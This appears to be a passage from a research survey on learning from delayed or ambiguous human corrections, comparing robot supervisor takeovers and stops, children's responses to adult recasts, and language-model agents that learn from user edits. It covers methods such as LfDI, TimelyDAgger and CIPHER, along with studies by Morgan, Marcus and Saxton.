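If the outputs are identical, both distances are zero and the penalty is 0.25. If d₊ is 1 and d₋ is 3, the penalty falls to about 0.014.

In simulated city traffic with 80 other vehicles, the car drove longest and furthest without an intervention when it used both Backtracking and sub-goals. But the expert was mainly a standard steering controller that followed a planned route, and a person took over only when the car got stuck. Bi and colleagues also did not vary the delay, so the experiment shows that the two techniques improve driving, but not that they correct for human reaction time. They also tried Backtracking on a one-tenth-scale truck among pedestrians. It needed less new data in later rounds, but they did not compare it with another method. They call their way of approximating the expert's intended behaviour a heuristic.

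Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested a similar adjustment with 43 drivers in a simulator. The car controlled its own speed on a fixed route, and the drivers could override it with the pedals. After each drive, the software moved every pedal intervention to an earlier part of the road. If dᵢ is a point in the intervention and dₙ is its end, the new position is

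dᵢ′ = dᵢ − 0.5(dₙ − dᵢ).

If a driver pressed the accelerator from 100 to 140 metres along the road, the software stretches the correction to run from 80 to 140 metres. It can move the start back by at most three seconds of driving, and by less near sharp bends. To allow for overreaction, it then sets the new speed halfway between its old speed and the driver's. If the car was doing 50 km/h and the driver wanted 60, it does 55 on the next drive, and 57.5 on the one after if the driver asks for 60 again.

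The drivers were significantly more satisfied with the adaptive version than with the original, and they intervened significantly less often. But the original did not learn at all, so the comparison does not show how much moving the interventions helped. The formula also moves a long intervention further than a short one, although someone who held the pedal for four seconds did not necessarily react later than someone who held it for two. Schwager and colleagues chose the factor of 0.5 by inspecting earlier data. The formula may suit preferences about speed, where the driver can correct the result on the next trip, but it would be a poor way to decide how close a robot may go to a staircase.

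### Asking supervisors how late they were

People often know that they acted late, even if they can't say by how many seconds. Zhu and colleagues use this knowledge in a method called Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI). The supervisor gives each intervention one of four grades:

1. The agent made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a serious mistake that would have led to a crash within ten steps, slowed down a lot, or missed a clear chance to finish the task.
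3. It was in a critical state and needed immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor took over too late to save it.

The supervisor can grade the interventions after all the runs finish. If an agent crashes while driving without supervision, the software automatically assigns a grade of 4.

The grades fit into a model in which each action has a cost. The supervisor adds up the costs over the last w steps and intervenes when the total exceeds a threshold α. Suppose each step towards the stairs costs 0.2. An attentive supervisor with an α of 1 intervenes after the sixth step, and a distracted one with an α of 3 after the sixteenth. If the robot takes two steps a second, these are 3 and 8 seconds. A single action with a cost of 5 would make both supervisors intervene immediately.

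This model represents a delay as a tolerance for accumulated error. It does not distinguish a person who noticed the danger late from one who noticed it immediately but waited to see whether the robot would recover. Zhu and colleagues observed both kinds of delay in their experiments.

The software learns the costs by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in an intervention at threshold αᵢ must have a total cost above αᵢ, while a stretch with no intervention at threshold αⱼ has a total cost of at most αⱼ. The interrupted stretch therefore costs more whenever αᵢ is at least αⱼ. For example, a stretch that ended in a grade 3 intervention must cost more than a quiet one at a threshold of 2. But the software can't rank a stretch that ended in a grade 1 intervention against a quiet one at a threshold of 3, because the quiet one may have accumulated a cost of 2.5 without the supervisor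 intervening.

Let Cᵢ and Cⱼ be the totals that the cost network currently predicts. The probability it gives to the first stretch being worse is

P = exp(Cᵢ) / (exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ)),

and if the grades show that the first stretch was worse, the penalty is −ln P. With totals of 2 and 1, P is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. With the totals the wrong way round, the penalty is 1.31.

These comparisons only require the steps before a takeover to have a higher total cost, without labeling every step as bad. An action that also appears in many quiet stretches, such as braking smoothly, can therefore keep a low cost. This is an advantage over a fixed window, although the comparisons still miss a mistake made more than w steps before the takeover.

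Comparisons alone leave the costs poorly determined, since they concern only differences between totals. Zhu and colleagues therefore add random noise ε to the expert's own actions and train the network to give the altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise:

(c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

If the expert steers at 0.3 and the noise changes this to 0.5, the altered action should cost 0.2. Finally, they train the policy to choose actions with a low cost in every situation and to copy the expert's actions where the expert was driving:

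c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖².

Both networks also have a small penalty on large weights.

The researchers tested LfDI on three simulated driving tasks with human experts. They asked the experts to intervene promptly at first and to tolerate more error as the policy improved, in imitation of growing trust, so some of the delay was deliberate. The table gives the share of test runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

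| Task | LfDI | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% |

In the highway test, the LfDI car travelled nearly twice as far as HG-DAgger's and seven times as far as the car that used Expert Intervention Learning, which drove faster but failed on every run. Zhu and colleagues explain that late interventions cause Expert Intervention Learning to rate uninterrupted driving too highly. They had already adapted the method to label a step good only if it came more than 30 steps before an intervention.

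The results for the other two tasks are weaker. At the roundabout, LfDI completed the task in 72 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent for each of the other two methods. At the intersection, the methods had similar completion rates, and their crash rates differed by only slightly more than one standard deviation. The highway task also had the most data, with over 2,200 interventions compared with about 800 and 1,000 in the others.

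LfDI had more information than the other methods because it used the grades and some extra runs without supervision. Without the extra runs, its highway crash rate rose from 34 to 50 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' grades with the target grades they had set before each run, the crash rate rose to 58 per cent. The method therefore depends on supervisors who can judge their own lateness, though even the inaccurate grades were better than none. The noise penalty mattered more because the crash rate was 99 per cent without it.

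To find out how much harm delay does, the researchers turned to Humanoid, a simulated walking robot that is too hard for people to control. A program took the supervisor's place and intervened when the difference between the robot's actions and an expert policy's actions had built up too far. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size:

| Interventions | Average reward | Standard deviation |
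|---|---|---|
| Low delay | 4,165 | 194 |
| Average delay | 3,714 | 310 |
| High delay | 3,343 | 323 |

High delay reduced the reward by about a fifth. LfDI reached a reward of 3,863 on the high-delay data, recovering more than half of the loss, although the results varied widely. A method that learned from direct comparisons between stretches did almost as well, reaching 3,739. The program's delays followed the threshold model exactly, but people's delays may not.

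LfDI's cost function does not include a line between permitted and forbidden, but an engineer could use the grades to estimate where that edge is. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor gives the stops at 9.4 and 9.8 metres a 1 and the stop at 10.6 metres a 3. If a 1 means that the robot was still safe and a 3 means that it was not, the edge is between 9.8 and 10.6 metres. The stop positions alone could not show this, because they don't include the supervisor's judgment of how much danger the robot was in. That judgment may also be wrong, since a nervous supervisor might give a 3 to a robot that was nowhere near the stairs.

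### Choosing a better moment for the takeover

If the robot decides when to ask for help, the engineer can adjust the timing before the next takeover instead of correcting for it later. *TimelyDAgger*, by Zhao and colleagues, does this for large robot policies. It compares the policy's internal representation of the current scene with those from successful demonstrations, and calls an expert to complete the task when the difference exceeds a threshold.

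In this setting, a takeover that comes too early wastes the expert's time. Suppose a task takes 200 actions, the robot can't do the last 40, and the expert has time for 1,000 actions. The expert can show the difficult part five times by doing the whole task each time, or twelve times by taking over with 80 actions left.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated drawer task, using the same number of expert actions for each takeover time. The policy succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts when the expert had taken over immediately and 78 per cent when the expert had taken over at step 80.

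Their method adjusts the threshold by looking at the expert's first few actions. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the takeover was probably late, so the software lowers the threshold and the robot asks sooner next time. If the expert does what the policy would have done anyway, the takeover was probably early, so the software raises the threshold. Otherwise it leaves the threshold alone. The update is

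new threshold = old threshold × exp(−βy),

where y is 1 for a late takeover, −1 for an early one and 0 for neither. With a β of 0.1, a reversal lowers the threshold by about 10 per cent. If the expert first reverses and then agrees with the policy, the reversal counts.

The method had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of task and policy. Zhao and colleagues also tested late takeovers, using one program in place of a human gate and another as the expert. The first program took over only after signs of failure, and this produced worse policies than full demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations, even though both used the same number of expert actions. The comparison measures the effect of late takeovers, but not how late people actually are. The method also did best on a real robot that had to insert a cable, but this result is hard to weigh because they report selected sequences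 of 30 trials.

*TimelyDAgger* doesn't require a supervisor's reaction time, but it assumes that the expert's first actions are meaningful. A supervisor who has just looked up from another task might hold the robot still for a second, and the software would learn nothing about its timing. The expert's first actions could still be useful in a human-gated robot's log. If the delivery robot's supervisor usually starts a takeover by backing away from the stairs, their takeovers are probably late. A stop doesn't provide this clue because the supervisor never drives.

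Another option is to help people act sooner. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show the supervisor a line of dots marking where the agent will be over the next second if it repeats its current action. The supervisor doesn't have to imagine the path, and takes over if the dots lead to a crash.

Earlier takeovers create a new problem, because the agent no longer enters the dangerous situations and nobody shows it what to do there. The method therefore applies each correction to the first L predicted situations as well as the present one. In each of them, it trains the policy to prefer the human's action a_h to the agent's action a_n. The penalty in a situation s is

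−ln σ(β ln π(a_h | s) − β ln π(a_n | s)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is 0.1. The policy also learns to copy the human's actions in the situations where the human really took them.

Suppose the supervisor brakes when the delivery robot is at 9.0 metres, moving at 2 m/s and choosing ten actions a second. With L at 4, the robot also learns to prefer braking at 9.2, 9.4, 9.6 and 9.8 metres, although it never reached those positions. This is sensible for braking. But if the supervisor steered left through a doorway at 9.0 metres, steering left at 9.8 metres might send the robot into the wall.

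Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound on how far the policy falls short of the human's. The shortfall is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here ε is the training error, δ_pref measures how often the borrowed correction is wrong, and δ_dist measures how much the situations in the training data differ from those the agent encounters. A larger L raises δ_pref and lowers δ_dist. In the driving simulator, an L of 4, or 0.4 seconds, worked best, and success declined at longer horizons.

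Five students who were experienced at video games supervised the simulated car. After 10,000 steps, of which people had driven 2,900, the policy succeeded in 76 per cent of test runs. ThriftyDAgger reached 45 per cent, Intervention Weighted Regression 23 per cent and Expert Intervention Learning 1 per cent. The students had practised until they could complete ten runs in a row, so ordinary supervisors might do worse.

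The other experiments used neural networks as experts. In one, the full method succeeded in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 42 per cent when the policy only copied the expert's actions, so the predicted situations helped a great deal. But these experts had no reaction time and intervened whenever the forecast showed a crash or the car was too slow. The only evidence that the method works with human timing is the students' results, which come from a simulator. Cai and colleagues also assume that the expert always knows the best correction.

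Forecasts would make the stairwell safer but would change the bias in the log. Suppose the supervisor reacts when the end of a one-second forecast reaches 9.0 metres, and still takes 0.8 seconds to press the button. At 2 m/s, the stop moves from 10.6 metres to 8.6. The robot no longer enters the forbidden region, but an engineer who takes this stop as the edge will forbid 1.4 metres of safe corridor. The engineer can add back the distance covered by the forecast, because the software sets its length. This works only if the supervisor reacted to the end of the forecast. If they reacted as soon as the forecast pointed towards the stairs, the engineer has another unknown to measure.

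## What children get from corrected versions of their sentences

Children learning to talk often can't tell that they have been corrected, whereas an engineer who doesn't know how late a stop came at least knows that somebody pressed the button. When a two-year-old says "See ball", a parent may well answer "See the ball" and carry on with the game. This reply is called a recast, and it contains no sign that the child's version was wrong.

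Psychologists have argued about recasts for decades because of the problem that Gold described. Young children often switch between "See ball" and "See the ball" for months, and no correct sentence they hear shows that "See ball" is forbidden. Some theorists concluded that children must have innate constraints on the grammars they will consider. Others replied that recasts supply the missing negative evidence, which would make many of those constraints unnecessary.

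Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995) invent two exchanges in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* to show why recasts are ambiguous. In one, a child asks "What that can do?" and the parent says "What can that do?" In the other, the child says "He turned the light on" and the parent says "Yes, he turned on the light." Both parents move one word, but only the first corrects a mistake, since both word orders in the second exchange are correct. Only someone who already knows English can tell the difference. Parents also rephrase their own sentences, which suggests to a child that rephrasing is just something people do.

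A recast may also leave part of the mistake in place. One child in the transcripts that Morgan and colleagues studied said "Sun fall down", and the adult asked "The sun fall down?", adding the missing article but repeating the wrong verb.

### Do adults respond differently to mistakes?

Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied parents' open approval and disapproval in 1970 and found that parents were no more likely to say "right" after a grammatical sentence than after an ungrammatical one. Parents mostly reacted to whether what the child said was true. For example, when a child said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", the adult answered "That's right." Parents rarely correct grammar openly, though in one well-known case an adult corrected a child's double negative eight times in a row.

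Later researchers looked at less direct responses. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984) found that adults repeated 21 per cent of the ill-formed sentences of the youngest children they studied. That figure, cited by Morgan and colleagues, includes exact repetitions as well as recasts and expansions. Bohannon and Stanowicz (1988) used a narrower category and found that adults recast 15 per cent of ill-formed sentences. These studies and several others found that adults more often recast or expand a young child's sentence when it contains a mistake, and more often repeat it exactly or move on when it is correct.

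How often adults reply with a corrected version of a child's sentence depends heavily on the mistake and on the child. Morgan and colleagues used Brown's recordings of three children known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. When the children left out an article, as in "See ball", between 35 and 41 per cent of the adults' replies supplied one or a similar word such as "my". When the children got the verb wrong in a question, as in "What that can do?", adults gave a corrected version in 26 per cent of replies to Eve, but in only 8 per cent to Adam and 6 per cent to Sarah.

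The link between mistakes and replies was statistically significant but not strong for all three children. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the published figures for articles give 0.19 for Adam, 0.14 for Eve and 0.24 for Sarah.

Even these figures may overstate how much recasts tell children, because the researchers sorted the replies using a knowledge of English that the children lacked. Morgan and colleagues counted a reply as a recast only if it corrected a grammatical mistake, so by definition no recast followed a grammatical sentence. A child who could recognise that category would need only one recast to be sure the sentence was ungrammatical. But a child can only notice something like "they said my sentence back with a change", and adults also make changes when they repeat grammatical sentences. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they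 chose these categories to give recasts the best possible chance of showing an effect.

### How many repetitions would a child need?

Corrected versions of a child's sentences are an unreliable signal of error. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, calculates that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical.

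The likelihood ratios used earlier for the stairwell give a similar answer. Suppose that adults repeat 21 per cent of ill-formed sentences, as in the 1984 study, and 12 per cent of well-formed ones, which is an invented figure. A repetition then multiplies the odds that the sentence is faulty by 21/12, or 1.75. Any other reply multiplies them by 79/88, or about 0.90. If the sentence really is faulty, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

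0.21 × ln(0.21/0.12) + 0.79 × ln(0.79/0.88) ≈ 0.032

each time the child says it. A child who begins with even odds and wants to be 95 per cent sure needs odds of 19 to 1. The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so the child has to say the sentence about 91 times.

The result is close to Marcus's figure partly by luck, because it depends heavily on the invented rate. If adults repeat 15 per cent of well-formed sentences, the child needs about 230 attempts, and if they repeat only 5 per cent, about 19. By the same calculation, a supervisor who interrupts 60 per cent of forbidden actions and 5 per cent of permitted ones would let a learner tell whether an action is forbidden in about three passes.

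Marcus's figure of 91 applies to a child who treats every sentence separately. A child who pooled "See ball", "Want cup" and all other sentences with a missing article would collect the evidence much faster. Adam's recordings contain 2,077 singular nouns that lack a required article, or about 72 in each two-hour session. At that rate, he would make 91 such errors in under three hours of talking.

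But pooling requires the child to know what the sentences have in common, and a recast doesn't show that either. Morgan and colleagues point out that the child first has to guess whether the error is in the grammar, the meaning or the pronunciation, and then how widely the correction applies. "See the ball" might show that every noun needs an article, or only nouns for countable things. A child who guessed the first would say "I want a water". An engineer has the same difficulty deciding whether to group a stop near the stairs with other stops at that distance, at that speed or on that floor. So pooling answers Marcus's objection about noise only if the child has already solved a harder problem.

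Marcus also objects that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages. The low recast rates for Adam's and Sarah's questions support him, as do several studies showing that adults' replies depend less on the child's grammar, or not at all, after age two. Since nearly all children learn to talk, a theory of how they do it can't require help that some of them don't get. This argument leaves open whether children who do get the help use it.

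### Do children improve after recasts?

Morgan and colleagues tested this with more than 9,000 nouns and 4,000 questions from the three children. They reasoned that if recasts act as corrections, the children should make mistakes less often after hearing them.

The researchers first looked at what each child said next. After leaving out an article, Adam included one with his next noun 23 per cent of the time if the adult had recast his sentence and 34 per cent if the adult had simply moved on. Eve's figures were 29 and 37 per cent. If recasts worked as corrections, the children should have included articles more often after them, not less. The differences disappeared when the researchers compared only later uses of the same noun. Recasts didn't prompt the children to correct themselves either. When Adam changed his usage within a turn after a recast, 3 of the 12 changes were improvements,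 compared with 11 of 22 after the adult had moved on.

Slower effects are harder to test. Morgan and colleagues point out that although the children's grammar improved as recasts accumulated, it would also have improved alongside anything else that accumulated over time, such as the number of animal crackers eaten. They therefore borrowed a method economists use to test whether interest rates predict employment. They removed the steady upward trend from the records, predicted each child's grammar from that child's earlier grammar, and checked whether adding the earlier rate of recasts improved the prediction.

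Recasts were related to later use of articles in all three children, but more recasts usually went with worse use over the following weeks. The pattern was the same for questions in Adam and Sarah. Eve's recordings contained too few sessions to analyse her questions.

Morgan and colleagues suggest that children take a recast to mean "That was one way of saying it. Now here's another." On this account, recasts help children add correct forms but also lead them to think the faulty ones are acceptable. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the same reply would be positive evidence for one form and a false permission for the other. This would explain why earlier experiments, which did not measure whether the old mistakes went away, found that recasts help children start using new constructions.

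The study is good evidence against a quick corrective effect, but much weaker evidence that recasts do harm. It covers only three children, and in the analysis of articles ("a" and "the") the researchers kept any term in the prediction that had a one-in-five chance or less of arising by accident. Some of the effects at the longest delays were positive. The study also measures recasts per noun, and because a recast can only follow a mistake, a fortnight with many mistakes tends to produce many recasts. The method allows for the child's earlier grammar, but a few hours of recording measure that grammar imprecisely, so the recast rate may still partly reflect how good the child's grammar already was. A robot's log could mislead an engineer in the same way, because a bad policy causes both more takeovers now and more failures next week.

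Morgan and colleagues describe another study, by Farrar (1992), of how 23-month-olds respond immediately after a recast. The children were two to three times as likely to imitate a small grammatical element, such as an article or a verb ending, after a corrective recast as after other replies containing it. They were also three times as likely to repeat their original mistake. These children seem to treat recasts differently from other replies, but many still repeat what they first said.

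### A clash between two forms

Matthew Saxton's *The Contrast Theory of Negative Input* (1997) proposes that when an adult's correct form directly follows a child's error, it reveals a conflict between the two forms and gives the child a reason to reject the error. Saxton argued that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of signal, because a recast doesn't need to express disapproval if the child notices that the adult has just used a different form for the same thing.

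He tested this on 36 children with an average age of five. They learned six invented verbs with irregular past tenses, such as "pell", whose past tense is "pold". Sometimes an adult supplied the correct form after the child made a mistake, and sometimes the child heard it without having made one. Every child experienced both conditions. The children were much more likely to produce the correct form when they had heard it after their own mistake.

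This experiment is a better test than counting recasts at home, because the researcher decided which verbs got which treatment and the children could not have known the verbs already. It also comes close to comparing a takeover with a demonstration, since the learner gets the same correct example either way and the only difference is whether it follows an error. But the experiment measured immediate effects, and a five-year-old repeating a new verb is very different from a two-year-old giving up a habit formed over several months.

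The result probably also depends on the use of the past tense. Most English verbs have only one past form, so a child who hears "pold" after saying "pelled" can reasonably conclude that "pelled" is wrong. The same reasoning fails for "turned the light on" and "turned on the light", because both are correct. If children assume that two forms can't share one meaning, contrast works well for verb endings but badly for word order.

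Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult Reformulations of Child Errors as Negative Evidence*, propose a reason why children might take recasts as corrections in ordinary conversation. They studied five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. In their view, adults reformulate a child's sentence to check what the child meant. The child recognises the intended meaning but hears different words, and infers that the adult is offering a correction. The difference between the two sentences also shows the child where the mistake was.

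This makes a recast more informative than a stop, which shows the learner no alternative to compare. However, the comparison relies on the adult keeping the child's meaning. If a child says "Lady hat on" and the adult asks "The lady has a hat on?", the child could compare the two sentences piece by piece. But when adults also add details or change the emphasis, some of the differences have nothing to do with a mistake.

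### Language models in place of children

Parents give several kinds of feedback at once, and researchers can't ethically withhold one kind from a child for years to see what happens. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used small language models instead. They first trained each model to predict the next word in adults' speech to children, using up to ten million words from CHILDES, a large archive of recorded family conversations.

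They then turned the adults' replies into rewards. For each kind of reply, they trained a second network to read a child's sentence and predict how favourable the adult's response would be. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce sentences that this network scored highly. Finally, an automatic classifier judged whether the sentences that the model produced were grammatical. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, compared with a model that had no such feedback:

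| Reply used as the signal | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Adult reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Adult asks for clarification, as in "what?" (counts against the sentence) | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Adult acknowledges, as in "okay" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Adult responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Adult stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Acknowledgement had no statistically significant effect. Requests for clarification did help, and they are the signal closest to a stop because they indicate trouble without showing a better sentence. Reuse of the child's structure helped more. Liu and colleagues explain that adults speak grammatically, so they tend to reuse a child's structure when it is well formed, without meaning to teach. In a corpus study by Fusaroli and colleagues (2023), children whose caregivers reused their structures more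 also showed more grammatical growth later.

Recasts may explain the last row of the table. An adult who recasts a sentence keeps its meaning, so the reply scores as close to what the child meant. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language model was therefore rewarded for the kinds of mistake that adults like to fix, though they have not tested this explanation. *Q-OIL* guards against the similar danger that a robot rewarded when humans help it will learn to get stuck.

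The gains also did not extend to minimal pairs, a stricter test in which two sentences differ in one grammatical point and the model should give the correct one a higher probability. None of the rewards based on real replies reliably improved performance on it. An idealised reward that targeted grammatical errors directly did, so the training method could have produced a gain. The models may have learned to produce safer sentences without learning which sentences are wrong, much as a robot can learn to avoid its supervisor's stops without learning where the forbidden region begins. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, because the published pairs cover only some of the mistakes children make.

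Their models received a score and never saw the adult's corrected sentence. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, did show their learner a better example. They gave an untrained student model the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a sentence and let it write the rest. A teacher model that had already finished its training completed the same opening. The student then learned from both versions, each with a reward of

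log(n̂/n),

where n is the number of training steps the student has had, and n̂ is the number at which a model normally produces text of that quality. Text typical of 5,000 steps earns log 10 if the student writes it after 500 steps, and minus log 10 if the student is still writing it after 50,000. The student alternated between three steps of ordinary training on text and one step of this exercise.

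To measure speed, Ma and colleagues recorded when the model's predictions of a word had made half of their eventual improvement. For common words in a collection that included speech to children, the averages were as follows:

| Training | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | about 870 |
| Text and the student's own attempts | about 790 |
| Text and the teacher's versions | about 400 |
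| Text, attempts and the teacher's versions | about 130 |

Rewarding the student for its own attempts hardly helped unless it also saw the teacher's versions. Students that got both were ahead of models trained on text alone at first, but ended with about the same vocabulary. They also had help that the count of training steps leaves out, including a teacher that had itself trained for 100,000 steps. When the teacher avoided 40 chosen words, the students learned those words more slowly but did eventually learn them. Ma and colleagues warn against applying their results to children.

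The teacher completed the same opening without reference to what the student had written, so its version was not a recast either. The two versions might be about different things, and comparing them would not show the student where its mistake was. A closer test would have the teacher correct the student's own faulty sentences. It would then compare that student with one that saw the same correct sentences without first making the mistakes, as Saxton did with children.

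### Recasts beside takeovers, stops and edits

Like an edit, a recast gives a corrected version of something the learner produced, and it usually comes while the learner is still engaged in the activity, as a takeover does.

| | Recast | Takeover | Stop | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it comes | After about 15% of faulty sentences in one study, and far more often for missing articles | Often with a weak policy, then less as it improves | Also less often as the policy improves | When somebody checks the output and thinks it worth rewriting |
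| How soon | Usually in the next turn of the conversation | During the run, sometimes well after the mistake | During the run, sometimes well after the mistake | After the agent has produced the output |
| Does it show the right form? | Usually, but it may leave other mistakes in place | It shows a recovery, which may not be what the agent should have done earlier | No | Usually, with other changes mixed in |
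| Does it mark the error? | Only if the learner compares the two sentences | It marks a moment, and the error may be earlier | It marks a moment, and the error may be earlier | It marks every change, including those that didn't matter |
| What else could cause it? | Checking the meaning, adding detail, varying the words | Slowness, nerves, personal preference, a robot's request for help | Nerves, impatience, an unrelated emergency | Taste, new information, a change of plan |
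| Can the learner tell that it is a correction? | Not reliably | It can detect the change of control but not the reason | It can detect the halt but not the reason | It can detect the changes but not the reasons |

Recasts and stops differ in their consequences. A child who says "See ball" has usually already got the parent to look at the ball, and the conversation continues even if the child ignores the recast and keeps leaving out the article. A robot that somebody stops near the stairs doesn't deliver its parcel, and an engineer can attach a penalty to the stop as well. So even if Morgan and colleagues are right that recasts don't eliminate mistakes, this is poor evidence that stops would fail to teach a robot, because the children may have had no reason to change.

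Children can also make the same mistake many times because it has no consequences. Adam left out an article 72 times in two hours, and each time the adults had another chance to respond. An engineer can't let a delivery robot approach a staircase that often, and each takeover moves the robot somewhere else, so the engineer doesn't see what it would have done next.

Another difference is the number of correct answers. A child who assumes that each verb has one past tense can treat every "went" as evidence against "goed", even in a conversation with somebody else. This matters because recasts are a small part of what children hear. In the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah, only about 5 per cent of the adults' articles came in recasts. The robot has no comparable assumption, since a safe delivery by the lift doesn't show that the route past the stairwell is forbidden.

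Morgan and colleagues also distinguish corrective evidence, which follows a learner's mistake, from cautionary evidence, which doesn't depend on one. Recasts and takeovers are corrective. Gold's informant gives cautionary evidence, because it labels incorrect sentences whether or not the learner has produced them. Corrections alone can suffice for a learner with unlimited time, but children learn quickly and make only a tiny share of the logically possible mistakes. Morgan and colleagues take this as a sign that children start with strong constraints on what they will try.

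Two mathematical proofs they discuss show how much such constraints can simplify the examples a learner needs. A 1973 proof assumed the equivalent of three constraints on the learner and needed examples with clauses nested up to 400,000 deep. A 1980 proof assumed slightly more than 20 constraints and needed clauses nested no more than two deep. The assumption that danger only increases towards the stairs helps an engineer in a similar way. Engineers can also mark the stairwell as forbidden on the robot's map before its first delivery, which provides the cautionary evidence that parents never give.

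## Learning from edits, refusals and interruptions of software agents

Software agents are language models that can also act, for example by sending messages, browsing the web or changing code. An engineer can mark a stairwell as off-limits on a robot's map, but nobody can list in advance everything that an agent with access to their email shouldn't do. People correct these agents often, usually to get a piece of work finished rather than to teach the agent anything.

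| Signal | Example | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Edited draft | The user deletes a sentence from an email | Which changes mattered, and why |
| Undone change | A programmer restores a file that the agent deleted | Whether deleting it was forbidden, mistaken or just too early |
| Refused permission | The user clicks "no" when the agent asks to run a command | Whether the command is dangerous or merely unnecessary today |
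| Cancelled run | The user stops the agent halfway through a task | Which step prompted it, or whether the user simply ran out of time |
| "No, not that" | The user objects in the chat | Whether "that" means the last action, the whole plan or a misunderstood request |

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, sorts user pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. Users correct an agent by supplying missing information or redirecting it, and reject its work by undoing or refusing it. A failure report, such as "the page is still blank", shows that the agent hasn't reached the goal, but not that it did anything forbidden.

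### One deleted sentence

Suppose the manager of the office building uses an agent to write email. It drafts a message to a client: "I hope you are well this week. Your parcel will arrive on Friday. The door code is 4471." The manager deletes the last sentence and sends the rest. There are at least three plausible reasons, and each has different consequences for later emails:

| Reason for the deletion | If a client asks for the code | If the agent wants to add parking directions |
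|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: outsiders must not have the code | Refuse | Add them |
| Taste: the manager likes short emails | Send the code | Leave them out |
| New fact: the code changed this morning | Send the new code | Add them |

If the manager meant to forbid sharing the door code but the agent infers that the manager prefers short emails, it will give the code to the next client who asks, which is a false permission. If the code had merely changed but the agent infers a prohibition, a client will be locked out.

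The agent could see ten more deletions of the same kind and still not know why the manager made them. It would learn more from an email in which the manager kept a long paragraph about parking and deleted only the code, because that would make a preference for brevity an unlikely explanation. If the manager had replaced 4471 with another number, the agent would have seen the new code. The agent could also ask, which would take the manager a few seconds to answer.

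### Writing down the reason for an edit

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use a language model to guess the reason for each edit and state it in words. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives all of a user's edits to a given draft, and that an agent given this preference would need the fewest corrections. The preference can vary with the task. For example, a user may want informal emails to friends and formal ones to superiors.

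Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. It compares the new task with earlier ones and retrieves the preference descriptions stored with the most similar task, or the five most similar.
2. If there are several descriptions, a language model merges them into one. The agent writes its draft with this description in its instructions.
3. The user edits the draft, and the software measures the size of the edit.
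4. If the edit is larger than a small tolerance, the language model writes a description of a preference that would explain it. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it has just used.
5. It stores the description with the task.

CIPHER therefore treats an unedited draft as approval of the description used to write it. This is reasonable for style, since a user who dislikes bullet points can see them in the draft. It would be a mistake for the door code, because the manager has nothing to correct in an email that never mentions the code.

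The size of an edit is its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. The agent tries to minimise the total over all its drafts. If we count in words, deleting "The door code is 4471" is an edit of size 5, while deleting "I hope you are well this week" is an edit of size 7. The pleasantry therefore counts as the bigger mistake, because the distance measures the user's effort and not the harm the sentence could do.

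Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. The documents came from five sources for the summaries and four for the emails, and each source had its own preference. News articles, for instance, had to be retold as playful stories for young children. The agent didn't know a document's source or the preference that went with it.

The language model GPT-4 played the user. When the researchers asked it directly to edit a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already satisfied the preference. They therefore had it decide first whether the draft needed editing at all. The table gives the total edit distance for the best version of each method on each task:

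| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference description for every document | 57,915 | 24,562 |
| Past edits given to the agent as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given to the agent | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. For summaries, learning a single description for every document was worse than learning nothing, which shows that a correction can do damage when an agent applies it too widely.

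CIPHER also made this kind of error on a smaller scale. The true preference for summaries of scientific abstracts was a tweet in simple English with emojis. By round 193 CIPHER had stored the description "Concise, conversational, and whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis", although bullet points belonged to the preference for Wikipedia pages. A description can evidently save a user work without accurately describing what they want. In the version that needed the least editing of emails, only 36 per cent of the descriptions were closer to the right preference than to the others, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

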